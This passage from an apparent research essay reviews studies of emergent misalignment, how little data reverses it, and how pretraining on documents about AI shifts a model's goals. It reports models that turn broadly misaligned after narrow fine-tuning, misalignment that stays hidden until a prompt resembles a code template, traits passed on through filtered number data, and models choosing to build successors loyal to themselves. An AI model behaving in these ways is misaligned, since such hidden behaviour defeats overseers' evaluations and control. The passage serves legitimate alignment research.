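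*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning eroding the model's earlier safety training. Erosion may contribute, but it can't be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a base model that had never had safety training, and Wang and colleagues produced it in a version of GPT-4o that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

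### Reversing the change with little data

If fine-tuning selects a character that the model already has, a little more fine-tuning should be able to select a better one. Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code for 35 more steps on secure code, with four examples per step. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent. Using the same amount of training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5 percent.

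Two later papers make this recovery look less secure. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly switched a 14-billion-parameter model between training on harmful and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and the model then resisted further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and training on harmful advice could misalign the model again. This shows that length alone can make a reversal look deeper than it is, but it doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, because the experiments used one model family and mainly one subject.

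Dubiński and colleagues found that standard questions can rarely reveal some misalignment. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, their insecure-code model looked almost perfectly aligned on these questions. When they asked for answers in the form of a code template, 0.41 percent of the answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the template.

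Mixing good and bad examples from the start hid much more misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary conversation passed the standard test but gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time when the prompt included the template. The model had apparently learned to behave well in conversation and badly in anything resembling the coding examples. The good examples identified the intended behaviour only in the situations they covered.

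Checking the content of training examples may not catch every bad influence. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. This risk is particularly relevant to weak-to-strong methods because they train one model on another's output.

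### Which goals pretrained models favour

In the weak-to-strong and insecure-code experiments, a little feedback appears to have selected among behaviours that the models could already represent. This reduces the number of examples needed, but the prior then determines which of the behaviours that fit those examples the model learns. Learning from few examples is therefore no evidence that a model has learned the intended goal.

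We have good reason to expect intended goals to be among the candidates. Human writing contains many examples of good conduct, and on language tasks, large student models trained on a weak teacher's labels often learned the real task. Training a coding model on correct health advice restored its answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that good conduct also generalises from narrow examples.

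The same writing also contains examples of bad conduct, and a model can learn from it most of what it needs to become the human simulator from the vault example. Emergent misalignment shows that a broad, unwanted behaviour can be easier to learn than a narrow one. The poor results for reward models suggest that a student may have the smallest advantage over its teacher on the tasks where overseers most need that advantage.

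In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the prior can be changed. They pretrained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on datasets with different content about AI systems. In short scenarios, each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as building a successor loyal to its developers or one loyal to itself.

The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Removing most text about AI from the training data reduced this to 31 percent. Keeping that text and adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved well, which made up about 1 percent of the data, reduced it to 9 percent. The improvement was about as large on scenarios that the researchers hadn't used to write the documents, where the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. After the same further training and a prompt to be helpful, harmless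 and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on the synthetic documents.

These results show that developers can deliberately use pretraining to make some goals more likely than others before any feedback arrives, but not that the better model had adopted a goal that would persist in other settings. The questions offered only two written options, and the improved prior didn't prevent emergent misalignment. A model trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems had a higher misalignment rate at first, 51 percent, but after further training it did better than the ordinary model.

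To find out whether models favour intended goals over human approval, researchers would need labels that fit both, and test cases where the two differ and the right answer is known. Any proxy for human judgment should also be as familiar to the model as human judgment is. Burns and colleagues meet every condition except the last in their main experiments, because small models' mistakes are unfamiliar to the model being trained. They suggest fixing this by having schoolchildren label examples for the strongest models. If a model trained on many of these labels still gave correct answers where children predictably go wrong, that would be good evidence that its prior favours doing the task over imitating the labeller. If it repeated the children's mistakes, more labels of the same kind would make the problem worse.
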